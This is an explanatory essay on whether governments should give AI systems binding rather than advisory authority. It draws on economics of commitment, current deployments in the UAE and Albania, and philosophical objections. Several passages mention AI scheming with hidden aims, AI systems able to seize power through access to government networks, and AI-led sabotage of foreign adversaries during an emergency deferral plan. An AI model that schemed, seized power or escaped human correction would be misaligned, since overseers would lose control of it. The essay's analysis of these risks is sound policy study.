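# When AI advice is ignored: the pressure to give AI systems binding authority in government

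## From advice to binding decisions: the terms and the scenario

Binding authority is the power to make a decision that takes effect without anyone else's approval. A judge has it over a verdict, and in many countries the central bank has it over interest rates. An advisory body can only recommend, and someone else decides. AI systems that work on policy have so far mostly held advisory roles. They forecast, draft and rank options, and a minister or civil servant chooses what to do with the output.

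Governments often ignore their own experts, and some have responded to the results by letting the experts decide, as Britain did in 1997 when it let the Bank of England set interest rates. As AI advice improves, governments could do the same with AI systems. There are roughly three views on whether they should. Some people would let AI systems decide wherever they decide better than officials do. Others would keep them advisory however good they become. A third group would give them binding authority over narrow matters, within limits set by elected politicians, who could withdraw that authority.

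### The scenario

The case for transferring authority to an AI system tends to start from a failure. Suppose a river authority runs an AI system that forecasts how much water will flow into a reservoir. One spring the system recommends releasing water to make room for a coming storm. Officials decline, because farmers want the water for the summer and an election is near. The storm arrives, the reservoir overflows and a town floods. An inquiry finds the recommendation and concludes that a release would have kept the town dry. People then ask why officials had any say, and a party campaigns to let the system open the gates itself.

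In this scenario, an AI system gives good advice, officials ignore it, harm follows that the advice would have prevented, and people demand that the system decide. Each step needs its own evidence. One correct warning shows little about the quality of the advice in general. Suppose the system recommended releasing water from the reservoir 20 times in a decade, and a storm big enough to flood the town followed 5 of those times. If officials had ignored all 20 recommendations, the town would have flooded 5 times and the farmers would have been spared a needless loss of water 15 times. The farmers lose nothing from a release before a real storm, because the reservoir refills. If a flood costs F and a needless release costs W, always obeying the system is better than always ignoring it only when 5F is greater than 15W, meaning a flood costs more than three times as much as the lost water. That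 is very likely true for a flooded town but may not be for a flooded car park. The public hears much more about the good advice that officials ignored than about the bad, because inquiries follow floods and nobody holds an inquiry into a release that officials were right to refuse.

It also matters why the officials refused. They may have distrusted the forecast, put the farmers' livelihoods ahead of a modest risk to the town, or wanted votes. Giving the system control of the gates would deal with the last of these, but it is much less clearly the right response to the other two.

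### Authority, legitimacy and accountability

Delegation means that elected officials hand a decision to another body, usually through a law they can later repeal. This is often an insulated body, meaning that it is unelected and politicians cannot easily instruct or dismiss its members. Its mandate is the stated goal and limits within which it must act. A mandate for the reservoir system might be to keep the town dry while losing as little water as possible, never to release more than a fixed volume per hour, and not to change the summer allocation to farmers. An override is a decision by the person or body in charge to depart from the advice or ruling.

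In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Someone can have formal authority but little real authority when they know less than their adviser and have no time to check the advice. For example, a manager who signs 300 release orders a month without opening the forecasts has the legal right to refuse any of them but very little control over what is released. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that something like this has already happened on a large scale. In their view, certain advanced AI systems act as "de facto centers of power", while administrative law's standards for delegation, reason-giving and judicial review still assume a human official. They describe their argument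 as largely conceptual, so it gives a reason to look for a gap between formal and real authority in a particular agency but doesn't measure how wide that gap is.

Legitimacy can mean the right to rule (normative legitimacy) or the public's belief that a ruler has that right (perceived legitimacy). Opinion surveys can measure only perceived legitimacy. After the flood, the townspeople might welcome the AI system taking control of the gates, while a constitutional lawyer might still hold that the river authority had no right to hand over that control.

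An accountable decision-maker is open to inspection, has to give reasons, and faces sanctions for deciding badly. An AI system can be inspected fairly well if it keeps complete logs. It can give reasons on request, though these may not match the process that produced the decision. Sanctions are harder to apply because dismissal, disgrace and prison work only on people. Any penalty for the system's mistakes therefore has to fall on whoever built it, bought it or was supposed to supervise it.

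### The steps between advice and command

A government that wants to give advice more weight can do so in several ways without handing over the decision. In this table, the adviser's influence over the outcome increases from top to bottom.

| Step | If officials disagree | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice | They ignore it, and outsiders never know | A civil servant's confidential memo to a minister |
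| Published advice | They ignore it in public view | A report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Duty to follow or explain | They may depart from it, but must publish their reasons | British ministers who set a carbon budget at a different level from the one their statutory climate advisers recommend |
| Default-binding recommendation | It takes effect unless they act to stop or replace it | The Medicare savings board that the US Congress created in 2010 |
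| Binding authority within a mandate | They live with the decision or change the law | The Bank of England setting interest rates to meet the government's inflation target |
| General executive power | They carry out the decision anyway | A head of government who chooses goals across all of policy |

The biggest jump is from the duty to explain to the default-binding recommendation, because the effect of doing nothing reverses. If a minister with a duty to explain stalls, the advice has no effect. A legislature facing a default-binding recommendation has to assemble a majority against it before a deadline, and a divided or busy legislature will often fail to. The recommendation then takes effect without anyone having agreed with it. Most real proposals for AI range from the duty to explain to binding authority within a mandate. Arguments about AI in government often go wrong because one side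 is picturing a published forecast and the other is picturing an AI serving as president.

Engineers have their own scales, which measure autonomy rather than authority. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, sorts AI agents into five levels by the human user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks as well as producing text. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* says that generative AI "may describe what should be done", while agentic AI can attempt to do it. Autonomy in this sense is how much a system does between one human input and the next, while authority depends on whose approval the result needs. An agent could work through forty steps of a benefits claim alone and then wait for a signature. *Levels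 of Autonomy* adds that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design choice, separate from its capability. The same is true of authority, so a highly capable system may be limited to giving advice while a mediocre one makes binding decisions.

### Where AI stands in government in late 2026

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest, at least in what it has announced. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, set a target of moving half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making". The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* adds that the government will assess ministers and directors general on how well and how quickly they adopt the technology, which gives them a reason to hand over tasks even where they have doubts.

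The first four agents followed in May, covering procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support, according to Dubai Media Office. In November the cabinet approved an overall strategy and a shared platform called FedAI, which The National links to the prime minister's plans for AI across government services (*UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'*, 2026). Ministries can build and run their own agents on the platform, inside secure government infrastructure, and the partners include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud (Faisal, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, 2026).

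It is less clear how much these agents may decide. On the official portal, the UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026) describes systems that "make decisions and carry out authorised tasks". The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026) reports that people keep control of consequential decisions. More than 100 federal officials met in August to start the strategic part of the project under the slogan "Human leads, AI enables", according to the news agency ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). These statements are consistent if officials sort tasks into those an agent may decide and those on which it may only recommend. The August meeting began work on frameworks for sorting them, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA à base d'agents dans l'administration entre dans le dur* (2026), which summarises an article from the trade site AI News.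 The UAE had not published the frameworks at that point, and Le Fil IA adds that no government had published a reliable method for telling the two kinds of task apart.

The sorting matters far more than the headline figure. "Half" refers to sectors, services and operations, so the UAE could reach its target by having agents renew a great many licences without making any politically important decisions. An agent that renews a licence without an official's approval does hold binding authority, but within a very small mandate.

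At the top of the same government, AI is still an adviser. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed said that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025). Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* now describes it as an advisory member of all federal, ministerial and government company boards. In September 2026 the cabinet also launched a Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 specialised AI advisors that analyse each proposal before ministers, estimate its financial, economic, social and environmental impact, and make recommendations. The official account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, does not mention the earlier system, so it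 is unclear how the two relate. It says the matters presented will be kept confidential, which puts the Cabinet AI Advisor on the lowest step, private advice. At the same meeting the cabinet approved an AI-supported system for issuing its decisions, meant to keep work going and speed decisions up, which could matter more in time. Nothing in the announcement removes the ministers' approval, but a cabinet that issues decisions faster with AI help will have less time to read what it approves, and real authority can shift to the AI that way without any change in the law.

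In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named Diella, until then a virtual assistant on the government's services website, as a minister, and said it would take over public tenders to end corruption in them. But the president's decree on the new government made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, which left Diella with no power of its own to award a contract.

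The title "virtual minister" was still in use in November 2026, when Diella appeared by video to present a new model of centralised procurement, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. At the presentation, Rama said technology would support every stage of the process while decision-making stayed human, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government page. He also said the government was only now ready to start building the new electronic system. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has set autumn next year as the target for bringing AI into public procurement, according to the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*.

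For now, then, Diella is an advisory system, but the plan Rama described would still give it considerable practical authority. It would draw company records from more than 40 public registers and oversee the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids. Whoever writes the specification for a tender can strongly influence who wins, no matter which human signs the contract.

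Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, reportedly gave an AI system called SKAI a voting seat on its board in October 2025. Neither the Emirati cabinet nor the Albanian government has given software this kind of formal authority. It falls short of binding authority because a single vote takes effect only as part of a majority, and it does not fit neatly on any of the steps in the table. How much the vote matters depends on how often the human members split evenly.

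The UAE wants speed and lower costs, and Rama's stated target was corrupt human officials. None of these governments acted because officials had ignored good AI advice and people had suffered for it. That scenario is still a forecast, though AI is already gaining authority for other reasons. The UAE is also not an electoral democracy, so its programme is weak evidence about what voters elsewhere would demand or accept.

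After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, however, China's account of the talks said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America (2026) in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese phrase is also vague enough to allow most of the arrangements in the table. Read strictly, it requires a person to approve each decision, which would rule out even the automatic licence renewal. But it could also mean only that people wrote the mandate and can repeal it, in which case an AI system could set interest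 rates and still count as under human control.

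## The case for letting the AI decide

The most exact argument for taking a decision away from elected officials comes from economics. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977) showed that a government can know what its policies will do, want only what the public wants, pick the best available policy every time, and still leave people worse off than if it had committed itself to a rule in advance. This happens because of time inconsistency, which means that the policy that was best to plan in advance is no longer the best choice when it is time to carry it out.

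One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody lived there, but once people do, protecting them is worth the cost of a levee. The government announces that it will never build one. People don't believe it, because they can see that any reasonable government would protect several hundred families once they had moved in. So they build houses, and then the government builds the levee. By then, an adviser who recommended against the levee would be wrong. The government needed to act before anyone built, either by banning houses or by finding a way to make its refusal believable.

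The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), which accompanied their Nobel prize in economics, describes a starker case. A government promises savers a low tax on their capital. Once people have saved, a high tax can't discourage the saving they have already done, so the government does best to tax capital heavily and spare wages. Savers expect this, so in the model they save nothing, the tax on capital raises nothing, and wages bear the whole burden.

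### Why advice cannot fix inflation

Inflation is the case that changed how governments work. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a stripped-down version of the model in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Time Inconsistency and the Inflation Bias* (2014). Society's loss in a given year is

L = ½π² + ½w(y − k)²

where π is inflation, y is output measured in per cent above its normal level, k is the output society would like, and w is how much it cares about output compared with inflation. The target k is above zero because something, such as a badly designed tax, keeps normal output lower than people want. Workers and firms agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If inflation turns out higher, wages buy less, firms hire more people and output rises. So output equals surprise inflation, meaning actual inflation minus expected inflation.

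Let w be 0.5 and k be 2. Suppose an official promises zero inflation and everyone believes it. If the official keeps the promise, output stays at its normal level and the loss is 1.0, entirely because output is 2 per cent below the target. But once people have signed their wage contracts, the official could allow inflation of 0.67 per cent, which would raise output by 0.67 per cent and cut the loss to 0.67. Society would be better off by its own measure, so even an official with no election to win has a reason to break the promise.

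People learn to expect this. If they expect inflation of 0.67 per cent, the official's best choice rises to 0.89, and if they expect 0.89, it rises to 0.96. The process stops at w times k, which is 1 per cent, where a further surprise would do as much harm as good. Everyone now expects 1 per cent and gets it, so there is no surprise and no extra output. The loss is 1.5, instead of the 1.0 that a kept promise would have given.

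Advice cannot remove this loss, because the official who hears it still has an incentive to depart from it. If an adviser recommends zero inflation while everyone expects 1 per cent, following the advice would push output 1 per cent below normal and raise the loss to 2.25, so the official is right to refuse. Officials also ignore advisers whose motives they suspect, but this problem would remain even if the official trusted the adviser completely. The better outcome requires people to believe, before they agree their wages, that nobody will be able to choose inflation later.

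More intelligence would not help either. An AI system that shared society's preferences exactly, and was free to act on them each year, would also end up at 1 per cent. Kydland and Prescott stated explicitly that the case against discretion does not rest on policymakers being "stupid or evil". The argument supports commitment, and giving a decision to someone else helps only to the extent that it provides commitment.

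Governments can also make their commitments credible while leaving the decision with elected officials. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes later work in which officials keep inflation low to protect their reputation, because if they break one promise, nobody will believe the next. Kydland and Prescott preferred rules that are slow to change, and suggested that Congress could pass economic rules that take effect only after two years.

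### A banker who cares more about inflation

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff proposed the remedy that leads most directly to delegation, which is to appoint a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does and then let that person decide. In the example, a banker who gives output half the weight that society does would produce inflation of 0.5 per cent, and one who ignored output altogether would produce zero. The banker needs no willpower to resist creating surprise inflation, because someone with those preferences finds it less attractive.

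The drawback is a weaker response to shocks. Suppose a jump in oil prices cuts output by 3 per cent just after people have agreed their wages. A decision-maker with society's preferences would allow an extra point of inflation, which softens the fall to 2 per cent. The banker who gives output half the weight would let output fall by 2.4 per cent, and the one who ignores output would allow the full 3. This table gives society's average loss under each, where a "typical" shock is one standard deviation.

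| Who decides | No shocks | Typical shock of 2% | Typical shock of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official with society's preferences | 1.50 | 2.17 | 3.00 |
| Banker who gives output half the weight | 1.13 | 1.85 | 2.75 |
| Banker who ignores output | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.25 |

The banker who ignores output does best of the three when there are no shocks and worst when shocks are large. Rogoff therefore concluded that the ideal banker places a "large, but finite" weight on inflation.

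Lars Svensson later found a way to avoid the trade-off, at least in the simplest version of the model. In *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, the banker has ordinary preferences, but the inflation target is lower than the rate society wants. In the example, the target is minus 1 per cent. The usual temptation to inflate adds 1 percentage point, so inflation averages zero and the banker still responds to shocks as society would like. The losses are 1.00, 1.67 and 2.50, at least as good as anything in the table. So the decision-maker may not need unusual values if someone else chooses the goal carefully.

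The historical evidence is favourable but less clear-cut than the theory. According to the Royal Swedish Academy, central bank reforms in New Zealand, Sweden and Britain drew heavily on this research. Debelle and Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994), found that industrialised countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no slower growth. However, countries that dislike inflation may be more likely both to keep it low and to make their central banks independent. Debelle and Fischer also found that countries with more independent central banks lost more output in recessions. In the early 1980s, Germany lost about 3.6 per cent of a year's output for each percentage point by which it reduced inflation, compared with 1.8 per cent in the United States, even though the Bundesbank was famous for its independence and credibility. They concluded that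 a central bank can be too independent.

### From interest rates to taxes

If the argument works for interest rates, it seems to apply to other policies too. The economist Alan Blinder faced this question after working in the White House under President Clinton and then as vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. He recalled that White House discussions might begin with which option was best for the public but soon turned to interest groups and how the message would be received, while discussions at the Federal Reserve stayed on the merits. He attributed the difference to the rules each institution worked under, not to central bankers being better people.

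Blinder used to defend the Federal Reserve's independence on three grounds: monetary policy is technical, its effects take a long time to arrive, and the pain of fighting inflation comes before the benefit. In *Is Government Too Political?* (1997), he admitted that these reasons apply just as well to tax, health and environmental policy, which politicians decide. He chose to extend his argument to those areas rather than give up his defence of the central bank.

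Blinder's main illustration was an independent tax authority. Congress would decide whether to tax income or consumption, which activities to encourage and how much to redistribute. Presidential appointees with fixed terms would then work out the details and publish their reasoning. Congress could let them decide some matters outright, or it could have them draft a whole tax code for a single yes-or-no vote. Only the first option would give the appointees binding authority. Blinder offered the scheme "without necessarily advocating" it, but he expected it to produce a fairer and more efficient tax code. He also thought it might make Congress more accountable, because its members would have to say openly what they wanted taxes to achieve.

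The details of a tax code help some groups and hurt others. Lobbying does the most damage in this kind of policy, which is a reason to leave it to experts. But politicians may be the right people to decide who wins and loses, because that is a value judgement. Blinder called this "a genuine dilemma" and didn't resolve it. He expected governments to muddle through case by case.

Blinder (2024), in *Will the twain ever meet?*, returned to the subject with a more modest request, to move the line "just a bit more toward technocracy". He also explained why good economic advice fails. In his example, a tax break gives ten people $1 million each and costs 20 million people $1 each. The country loses $10 million overall, but a politician still gains, because the ten winners will be grateful and the 20 million losers won't notice. The politician's interests differ from the public's from start to finish,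 so this isn't time inconsistency, but advice is just as unlikely to fix it. Blinder doubts that teaching politicians more economics would help much, because a politician who understands the arithmetic still has the same reason to vote for the tax break.

He also predicts that politicians will delegate decisions that cause pain and keep those that hand out "goodies". Congress, for instance, let an independent commission choose which military bases to close after the Cold War, and the commissioners took the blame. If politicians delegate to AI systems in the same way, the systems may get binding authority over which hospital to close well before they get it over where to build a new one. Politicians would be delegating those decisions to avoid blame, rather than because the systems are good at making them.

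### From central bankers to AI systems

AI could make commitment easier. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that everyone could see when a government broke them, but simple rules work badly when something unforeseen happens. An AI system could follow a rule with thousands of conditions, and outsiders could run a copy of the system to check that it had. Rogoff's proposal also depended on a government finding a central banker with the right preferences, whereas a developer can try to train an AI system to have them.

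All of this works only if the government cannot change the system whenever it likes. If a minister can order new training each spring, people will expect it, and inflation in the example goes back to 1 per cent. Commitment conflicts with the power to take authority back, and a slow public procedure for changing the system is probably the best available compromise.

People who argue for giving AI systems broad authority mostly do so because they expect the systems to decide better than people, rather than because AI advice is ignored. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) goes furthest. Its pseudonymous author, a blogger who wrote it as a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought, wants AI systems eventually to make nearly all high-stakes decisions and to revise their values as they reason about ethics. The essay argues that evolution shaped people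 without regard for morality, whereas developers can aim for it, so there may be no low ceiling on how compassionate or scrupulous an AI system could be. It adds that superintelligent systems could handle problems too hard for people, such as dividing up the resources of space without a ruinous competition, and that some threats may develop faster than any person can respond.

The argument from speed is the easiest to check, because we can look at how quickly each decision has to be made. A reservoir gate may have to open within minutes, but a legislature can spend a month on a tax rate without losing much. Even for urgent decisions, officials can often approve a rule beforehand and let the system apply it, which gives it far less than general authority. It is harder to check whether an AI system is virtuous. Bentham's Bulldog points out that AI models already give more reasonable answers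 to high-stakes questions than most people do. That is some evidence of virtue, but it doesn't establish how a system would use power.

One argument against keeping such a system as an adviser is that if the AI is usually right when it disagrees with humans, most human vetoes will be mistakes. Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over a wiser AI to letting an amateur veto the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion. The analogy is good for competence but weaker for a system whose aims are in doubt, because we can assume Carlsen is trying to win.

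Bentham's Bulldog also expects people to ignore moral advice that they dislike. Many people who decide that eating meat is wrong still eat it. If AI systems recommended drastic action to reduce the suffering of wild animals, people would probably ignore them. The essay adds that people correct the moral errors they don't mind correcting, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones they most want to keep. On this view, people would ignore AI advice most often on the questions where it mattered most.

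None of this is a proposal for today's models. Bentham's Bulldog wants six conditions met first:

- strong evidence that the systems are not scheming, meaning that they have no hidden aims of their own
- real skill at moral philosophy, including a willingness to hold views that people don't hold
- values that stay open to revision, so that the systems don't lock in whatever they happen to believe at the start
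- preferences that are stable and change only for good reasons, which current models lack
- enough intelligence for the decision in question, and "immense cognitive superiority" before most decisions pass to them
- a good record on lower-stakes work, such as running a company, followed by a period of advising on high-stakes decisions

The second condition may be the hardest to test. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers and building philosophy benchmarks. But if the system reaches a conclusion that most philosophers reject, the survey can't show whether the system is right. A central bank's record is much easier to judge, because inflation figures come out every month.

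### Trust and decisions

A government could meet some of these conditions and not others, so it helps to distinguish handing over trust from handing over decisions. *Handoff*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, defines handoff as people granting AI systems "a position of trust, decision-making, or both". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew this distinction in March 2026. In a trust handoff, people put AI systems in a position to do them serious harm and rely on the systems not to. In a decision handoff, the systems decide on their own, either because the law lets them or because the person who signs simply follows their advice.

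A river authority that connects its advisory system to the gate motors places a great deal of trust in it, even if officials still make every decision, because the system could flood the town. Letting the system choose the visitor centre's opening hours gives it a decision but requires hardly any trust. Kokotajlo also argues that a system can deserve trust and still be the wrong one to decide. A charity's board might be sure that a candidate for chief executive would never lie to it or disobey it, and still reject the candidate for wanting to take the charity in a different direction.

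Kokotajlo expects powerful people to trust AI systems too early, while the risks are still greater than the benefits, and to hand over decisions too late, keeping a human in the loop long after that person mostly just slows things down. In between, there could be a period in which AI systems were able to seize power but had no authority to solve problems that they could solve better than people. This forecast has no data behind it, and Kokotajlo isn't confident in it. He notes that the example of the chief executive might justify waiting. Still, the forecast shows a weakness in the advisory position, because keeping a system advisory limits what it may decide but doesn't by itself limit what it could do with its access to government networks.

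Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny make a narrower proposal in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). Redwood Research studies how to use AI systems safely even when they may be untrustworthy. The essay mainly considers an emergency in which AI is improving very quickly and there is little time to make it safe. It proposes that people then defer almost completely to AI systems on the risks from AI itself, including strategy and the development of successor AI systems. People would still make the long-run choices about values, such as how to govern the Earth. Some group of people, or an institution that people ultimately run, such as a part of the US government, would also still be able to correct the systems.

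Greenblatt and Stastny would hand over to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because weaker systems are less likely to scheme and people can check their work more easily. These systems would then make their successors safer and wiser, and those successors would do the same. If the first systems are good enough and have about a month's lead over other dangers, the essay puts the chance of managing the risks at over 90 per cent, with a question mark. The essay is closer to a plan for a bad situation than to an argument that AI systems ought to govern. It mostly assumes that someone has already dealt with scheming, and it says that deferring in a rush would carry huge risks and that buying more time would be much better.

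### Agreed goals and contested ones

The economic argument is strong because people can accept it without changing their minds about what matters. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem arises even in a society of identical households. In the example without shocks, everyone can want the same commitment, however much they care about output. Someone who gives output ten times the weight, so that w is 5, would face inflation of 10 per cent under an official with the same preferences and full discretion, and would gain even more from a binding promise of zero inflation. With shocks, people disagree again, because those who fear for their jobs want a different banker from those who live on savings, but the range of that disagreement is fairly small.

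Moral advice about wild animals is different. Blinder compares Congress creating the Federal Reserve to Ulysses, who asked to be tied to the mast because he knew he would later want to steer towards the Sirens. People who ignore advice about wild animals haven't asked anyone to hold them to it, and many simply disagree with it. Giving an AI system binding authority would settle that disagreement in favour of one side. Even if the system were right, that alone would not give it the right to command, a point philosophers call the "expert/boss" objection. Much the same is true of the reservoir. The system can help people keep to an agreement about how to weigh the town against the farmers, but if they had no such agreement, it would impose the view of whoever sets its goal.

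Greenblatt and Stastny seem to avoid this by giving the AI systems the goal of surviving the arrival of powerful AI, which almost everyone shares. But the Redwood Research essay's examples of how the systems might buy time include sabotaging foreign adversaries. How much risk of war to accept for a few more months of safety research is a question about values, and it would come up in the first weeks of the emergency.

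One reply from advocates is that people with different goals can still agree to a commitment if they all gain from it. Kydland and Prescott themselves suggested that workers who controlled a government might choose a constitution that stopped them from seizing the wealth of the capitalist class. Capitalists would then save more, and wages would rise. Bentham's Bulldog proposes a similar deal in which people keep control of the solar system and AI systems decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Such deals work when there is plenty to share and neither side much minds what the other does with its part, but a government deciding where to put a prison has much less to share out.

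Another reply tries to turn disagreements about values back into a problem of commitment. Bentham's Bulldog argues that people have a reason to follow the values they would hold after better reflection, even if they don't hold them now. In the same way, someone about to drink from a glass they don't know is poisoned has a reason to stop, because they would want to stop if they knew more. But it is hard to find out what those values are. A chemist can test the glass, and Ulysses knew about the Sirens before he set out, but people would have to ask the AI system what they would believe after ideal reflection, and they would first have to satisfy themselves that it was good at philosophy.

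The last reply is the strongest. Leaving decisions with elected officials also settles contested questions without the consent of anyone who has no vote. Bentham's Bulldog expects almost all future minds to be digital and fears that people will neglect their interests, as they have often neglected those of outsiders. If AI systems would treat such minds better, handing over power could help billions of them for every person who lost a say. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future in which nobody deliberately pursues moral values would be worth less than a tenth as much as one built on a compromise between reasonable moral views. If those numbers are right, almost any loss of democratic control would be worth it. But they are guesses, and they also depend on digital minds having interests that count and on AI systems caring about those interests more than people would. They have little bearing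 on whether software should set tax rates or open a reservoir gate, because nearly everyone affected by those decisions is a person who already has a vote.

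## The case for keeping AI advisory

People who want AI to stay an adviser can agree that an AI system would often choose better than a minister, and that some people will suffer because ministers ignored its advice, but they deny that this gives the system a right to rule.

Philosophers worked out the main arguments for this view with human experts in mind. Their premises differ, and the easiest way to see how is to ask which arguments would still count against letting an AI system govern if it were always right about both facts and values.

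### Knowing best

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowing best to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy". The argument he is attacking goes roughly like this, as Lippert-Rasmussen (2012) sets it out in *Estlund on Epistocracy*:

1. Political questions have true answers.
2. Only a small group of people knows them.
3. If so, that group should rule.

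Estlund argues that knowing more than other people about political questions does not give someone the right to rule them. Many democrats instead deny that these questions have true answers, or that some people know them better than others, but Estlund thinks both claims are hard to deny. A doctor may know better than you do whether you need an operation, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from your consent. Most people never consented to their government, so anyone who wants experts to rule has to show that expertise can take the place of consent. Estlund uses religion as a counterexample, since if knowing the truth were enough, whoever holds the true religion should rule everybody else, including people who honestly doubt it.

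Estlund's own argument starts from the premise that nobody may rule others without a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Reasonable people can doubt that a particular group of experts knows best, even when it does, so the group's knowledge does not entitle it to rule. People who simply want to dominate others cannot veto a justification, because their objections carry no moral weight. But Estlund doesn't say exactly whose views count as reasonable, and the argument depends heavily on that.

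The economist Bryan Caplan challenged Estlund on this in a Cato Unbound debate (2006). In *The Bossy Majority*, Caplan argued that a panel of economists that blocks a tariff is mostly stopping the majority from bossing consumers around. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?*, he added that "because I know best" is a better reason for being in charge than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to assuming that democracy is right.

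Caplan's point is a good one against people who defend democracy because it counts everyone equally, but Estlund doesn't defend it that way. He points out that a coin toss would treat everyone just as fairly as a vote, and nobody wants to make laws that way. He thinks a democracy has to do better than chance and be the most accurate method that all reasonable people could accept, but it doesn't have to beat the best expert. He compares it to a jury. A proper trial binds people even when it reaches the wrong verdict, so a jailer may not free a prisoner because he privately thinks the jury was wrong. In the same way, river officials who refuse to release water before a storm may have made a terrible mistake, but they still had the authority to decide.

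Estlund's argument would still hold even if an AI system were always right, because he already grants that some people may be more accurate than any democracy. The argument depends on whether people could reasonably doubt the system. After 30 years of perfect flood forecasts, doubting the next one would start to look unreasonable. But people could still reasonably doubt the system's advice on how to share water between the town and the farmers, because no such record could show that it had the balance right.

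The argument also leaves much room for delegation. In *On Bosses*, Estlund says that legitimate bosses can exist, but that knowing best isn't what makes them legitimate. If a legislature voted to let the system run the reservoir, the system's authority would come from the vote, just as the Bank of England's comes from Parliament. Estlund's objection therefore defeats the claim that an AI system should have power because it knows best, but it doesn't show that elected officials may never give it any.

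### Guardians, equals and kind masters

The political scientist Robert Dahl (1989), in *Democracy and its critics*, devoted two chapters to guardianship, the idea that a specially qualified minority should govern. In an essay drawn from his book on the control of nuclear weapons, Dahl wrote that guardians would have to know what is good for the public, know how to bring it about, and have the virtue to pursue it. He argued that guardians could deserve to rule only if they met all three requirements, and that no identifiable group has ever shown that it does, so no group deserves to rule on those grounds. Shaveko (2024), in *The democracy and substantive justice*, finds two more arguments in Dahl's work: that an elite that knew what was right might not do it unless the people controlled it, and that only the people can say who belongs to the elite. Shaveko rejects all three arguments and ends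 up doubting universal suffrage.

Dahl's case depends more than Estlund's on human failings, so an AI system that was always right would weaken it more. As Rost (2026) notes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, a superintelligent system might appear to have the knowledge that Dahl thought no group of people could have. But people would still have to choose the guardian. Suppose three companies each sell a system they describe as always right, and the systems give different answers about whether to empty the reservoir. They can't all be right, and the people choosing among them can be wrong too.

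The philosopher Thomas Christiano holds that a government must treat its citizens as equals, and that they must be able to see that it does. Everyone can see that they have the same vote as their neighbours. A ruler whose reasoning nobody could follow might give everyone's interests equal weight, but the citizens couldn't tell, so it would fail Christiano's condition. Rost, who turns this and other theories into six tests for AI with governing power, thinks that a superintelligent system would face this problem even if it were always right.

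In one respect, however, Christiano's objection is weaker against AI than against human experts. Giving graduates extra votes would imply that everyone else's judgement is worth less. An AI system that decided for everybody would not rank any citizen's judgement above another's, except perhaps that of the people who built it. A system with a narrow job could also make it fairly easy to see how it treats people. The reservoir system could publish the value it puts on a flooded house and on a field without water, and people could check that a house in a poor area counts for as much as one in a rich area.

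Philip Pettit's argument is about freedom. It can be set out like this:

1. You are unfree if someone has the power to interfere in your life as they please, even if they never use it.
2. A government avoids having this kind of power over you only if you and your fellow citizens share control of it and can contest what it does.
3. People could not control or contest a ruler far more capable than they are.

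Such a ruler would therefore dominate people even if it treated them kindly, just as a kind master still dominates a slave. The first two steps are Pettit's, and the last applies his view to superintelligence, as Rost does. The argument would apply even to an AI system that was always right, because it doesn't depend on the quality of the decisions.

But Pettit's argument depends on whether people can control an AI system, not on whether it advises or decides. A system that makes binding decisions need not dominate anyone if parliament could switch it off next week and people could appeal its rulings. An adviser connected to the reservoir gates might dominate people if nobody could stop it from opening them. Pettit's view also conflicts with the economic case for commitment, because whatever stops a government from changing the decision-maker at will also makes the decision-maker harder to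 contest.

### When it makes sense to obey

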